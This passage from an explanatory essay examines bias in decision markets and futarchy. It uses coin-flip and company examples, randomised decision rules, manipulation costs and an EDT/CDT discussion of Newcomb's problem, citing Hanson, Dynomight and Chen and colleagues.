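Choosing a coin by its price before the reveal would have done little harm, since B was only one percentage point less likely than A to land heads. The harm could be much larger with other coins. If B had only a 20% chance of being always heads, and traders were 95% sure of a refund if it was always tails, its break-even price would be 83 cents. Acting on that price before the reveal would reduce the chance of heads from 60% to 20%. Waiting for the closing price works well in Bailey's market. If traders respond to the reveal, the closing prices select B when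 it always lands heads and A otherwise, which gives an overall 83.6% chance of heads.

### The claim that no payout rule works

Dynomight also argued that changing the payouts could not solve the problem. Let x be the price a trader pays, y the closing price and z the outcome. If y is below a fixed threshold c, the market cancels the bet and returns x. Otherwise, it may pay the trader any amount f(x, y, z).

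Imagine two traders betting on a coin. Both think there is a 50% chance that the market will close below c. Both expect heads 70% of the time if it closes at c or higher. They disagree only about the cases in which the market cancels the bets. The first trader thinks the coin would land heads 10% of the time in those cases, and the second thinks 50%. Their overall estimates for the coin are

- first trader: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%
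- second trader: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%

The two traders agree about every case in which the bet stands, so under any payout rule they expect the same return and will pay the same price. Nobody can therefore tell from the price that one believes 40% and the other 60%. Dynomight originally assumed only that the traders agreed about the average outcome when the closing price was above the threshold. A reader pointed out that the payout might depend on other parts of their beliefs, so the corrected version assumes that they agree about the probability of every combination of outcome and above-threshold closing price.

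The argument works, but it depends on traders getting full refunds if the market closes below the threshold and being unsure whether it will. A real decision market compares the prices of several options instead of using a fixed threshold, though Dynomight thinks the proof extends to thresholds that vary. The argument also concerns whether prices match traders' causal estimates, while an organisation needs only the best option to have the highest price, and inaccurate prices can still leave the options in the right order. Dynomight relies on cases like the two coins as evidence that the order can change too.

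### Information between the price and the decision

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of coin B was badly biased. He says this kind of bias can occur only if new information arrives after the market sets a price and before someone makes the decision. In Bailey's market, the bias was gone by the time the market closed. Anders_H gave a similar timeline when a reader asked when people would learn what had happened to Kim. The problem comes from events that traders expect to happen between their bets and the decision.

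Hanson recommends announcing the decision shortly before making it and using only the prices from just before that moment. He also wants the decision makers, and others who share their information, to trade in the market. In the company example, someone who knew the owner was hostile would push both share prices down, to 65 dollars with a dismissal and 60 without. Someone who knew the owner was not hostile would push them up to 105 and 100. Dismissal would then correctly look 5 dollars better in either case.

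Dynomight responded with a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day, a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn. If it is 1, the market closes at once and the coin with the higher price is flipped. If it is 2, everyone learns what kind of coin B is. Otherwise, nothing happens. The reveal and the close are equally likely to come first, so q is 50% and coin B should trade at about 74 cents. If the market closes first, it closes at that biased price.

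Hanson's answer is to treat each day as a separate decision between flipping coin A, flipping coin B and waiting. A new market just before each decision would let traders compare the coins using only what people knew at that moment. This should remove the bias, but the organisation would need enough traders for a new market every day.

Hanson also thinks harmful bias is rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he represents what traders know about a company as an oval of equally likely points, each giving the share price with and without the chief executive. He designed one oval so that the market would give the wrong advice, then tried many others and found that few of them led to wrong advice. This suggests that the bias often leaves the ranking of options unchanged, but these ovals are weak evidence about how often real boards would get bad advice.

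The Manifold newsletter likewise calls the two-coin market artificial, because traders knew the exact odds and that a reveal was coming. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, a serious defect in elections that people don't usually consider a reason to abandon them. The comparison is reasonable if organisations can control when they decide. But people often expect important news before a decision, even when nobody has scheduled a reveal.

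Another reply is that a trader whose own bid would cause the organisation to take an option cannot count on a refund if the option is bad. Suppose a trader thinks a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the market will flip it only if the closing price is above 50 cents. Five minutes before the close, she accidentally pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents. Because she moved the price herself, it is no evidence that somebody has discovered the coin is better than she thought, so she should sell. Dynomight accepts that someone who knows she is placing the last bet has reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would therefore wait until the last second.

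### Bias that traders create

Some critics of futarchy think traders can create a bias without any secret information about the decision. Suppose someone proposes an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. It would do more harm than good, but traders believe that a market would approve such a thing only when the economy was strong. Let national welfare be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, with both equally likely, and let the bull reduce welfare by 2. If traders expect the market to approve it 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad times, their estimates are

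- given approval: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 2 = 83
- given rejection: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65

The market would approve the bull even though an intervention to approve it would lower expected welfare from 75 to 73.

These prices could not last if everyone understood them. Once approval is clearly ahead, traders know that the market will approve the bull in good times or bad, so approval is no longer a sign of good times and its price should fall to 73. The price of rejection could stay too low for longer, because traders expect a refund on those bets. A trader confident that rejection was worth 75 could buy until its price rose above that of approval, and would then profit on average. But she might hesitate if she suspected other traders knew something bad about the economy. A groundless belief about what approval means could therefore survive, though this does not show that it would happen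 often.

There is little evidence from real organisations. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Ford in which employees predicted whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Where prices were low or middling, they greatly overstated a feature's chance of success. One critic thinks that employees inferred from the decision to test a feature that it must have some merit. But some of these features were never shown to customers, and the company may have cancelled the bets on them, so it is hard to tell why the prices were too high.

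Manifold users also played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against one person, choosing each move by decision market, and won 4–3. A player who chose moves at random would win such a match half the time.

### Deciding at random

If an organisation makes some decisions at random, those decisions reveal nothing about its motives or about what other traders know. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, the organisation returns everyone's money and decides however it likes, which may include following the market prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the organisation chooses by tossing a coin. Traders are then betting on a randomised experiment, so their prices estimate what each option would cause. In one decision out of 40, on average, an organisation with two options has to take the one it would have rejected.

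Economists and computer scientists had found another reason for randomising. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's result that a fully informed trader can sometimes profit by making an organisation choose a worse option. Suppose a market pays traders 100 dollars times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of a forecast, and charges them if they increase it. The market correctly gives option A a 60% chance of success. It gives option B 30%, but one trader knows the true figure is 50%.

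If she corrects the forecast to 50%, the organisation takes option A, cancels the bets on B and pays her nothing. If she raises it to 61%, the organisation takes B. Her forecast is now too high, but it is still closer to the truth than 30% was, and on average she earns

100 × [(0.3 − 0.5)² − (0.61 − 0.5)²] = 2.79 dollars

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that choosing the option with the highest forecast does not always reward honesty, whatever scoring rule the market uses. Yiling Chen and colleagues found that an organisation can guarantee such a reward only by giving every option some chance of being chosen and increasing the payments for options it was unlikely to take. Suppose it takes the option with the lower forecast 5% of the time and multiplies the payments in those cases by 20. An honest correction to 50% then earns the trader 0.05 × 20 × 4 = 4 dollars on average,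 more than the 2.79 dollars earned by raising the forecast to 61%. The 2.79 dollars includes a slight increase that the organisation also makes to payments for the favoured option.

The organisation can make the chance of taking a worse option as small as it likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that when the chance is small, payments vary widely and the organisation could lose a lot of money. In the example, an honest trader who corrects the forecast of option B receives nothing 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, she gains 480 dollars if the option succeeds and loses 320 if it fails.

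Some designs need less randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed decision rule can reward honesty if people report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. Their uncertainty about the other reports replaces the randomness in the decision. An organisation could also ask for less information. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, it is possible to get honest estimates of how good the recommended option is, but not of how good the others would have been.

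Hanson thinks randomly cancelling a planned change would usually do less harm than randomly making an unwanted one, so he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. That depends on how likely the proposal was to pass. If it had an even chance, fewer than one rejection in 20 would be random, so the price given rejection would still mostly reflect ordinary rejections. If it was 99% likely to pass, about five rejections in six would be random, and the price would be much more useful. In both cases, the price given acceptance would still be biased.

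Letting bets stand only after random decisions avoids this difficulty but can make manipulation cheap. Suppose a company wants a government contract worth a million dollars. In 1% of cases, the government tosses a coin to choose between two bidders and lets the bets stand. In 80% of the other cases, it chooses the bidder with the higher price in the market. If the company keeps its own market price higher, it wins the contract this way 79.2% of the time, while its bets are at risk only 0.5% of the time. It could stake 158 million dollars, lose all of it whenever the bets stood, and still break even on average. Making the bets 200 times larger would remove this advantage, but traders would need enough money to cover them. Running a thousand markets and announcing that bets will stand in only one, chosen at random, would reduce this burden because traders could use the same money in all of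 them.

### How far the EDT and CDT labels fit

Dynomight does not accept that the argument about the coins is a dispute between EDT and CDT. This seems right for anyone choosing a coin before the reveal. What kind of coin B is does not influence her choice, so choosing B is no evidence that it lands heads. She therefore values B at 59% and chooses A under both theories. The 90-cent price reflects a different probability, the chance of heads given that the market flips B after everyone has learned what kind of coin it is.

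An owner who used EDT would not follow the market either. She knows whether she is hostile, so dismissing the chief executive gives her no further evidence about that, just as smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion to someone who has noticed her urge to smoke. Given what she knows, dismissal is 5 dollars better. If she followed the market prices, she would be using a correlation that holds only for people who know less about her than she does. Her reasoning would be closer to what Vassend calls naive EDT than to the theory most evidentialists defend.

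The labels fit better in Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem. Hanson writes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices do not include. Here they differ even if no information arrives between the price and the decision, because the predictor has forecast what the market will choose. Letting insiders trade or announcing the time of the decision would not remove the difference, and the market would still take one box. If bets counted only when the decision was made at random and the predictor could not foresee it, the prices would favour taking both boxes by 1,000 dollars. An organisation that followed those prices the rest of the time would take both boxes, and the predictor would usually have left the opaque one empty.
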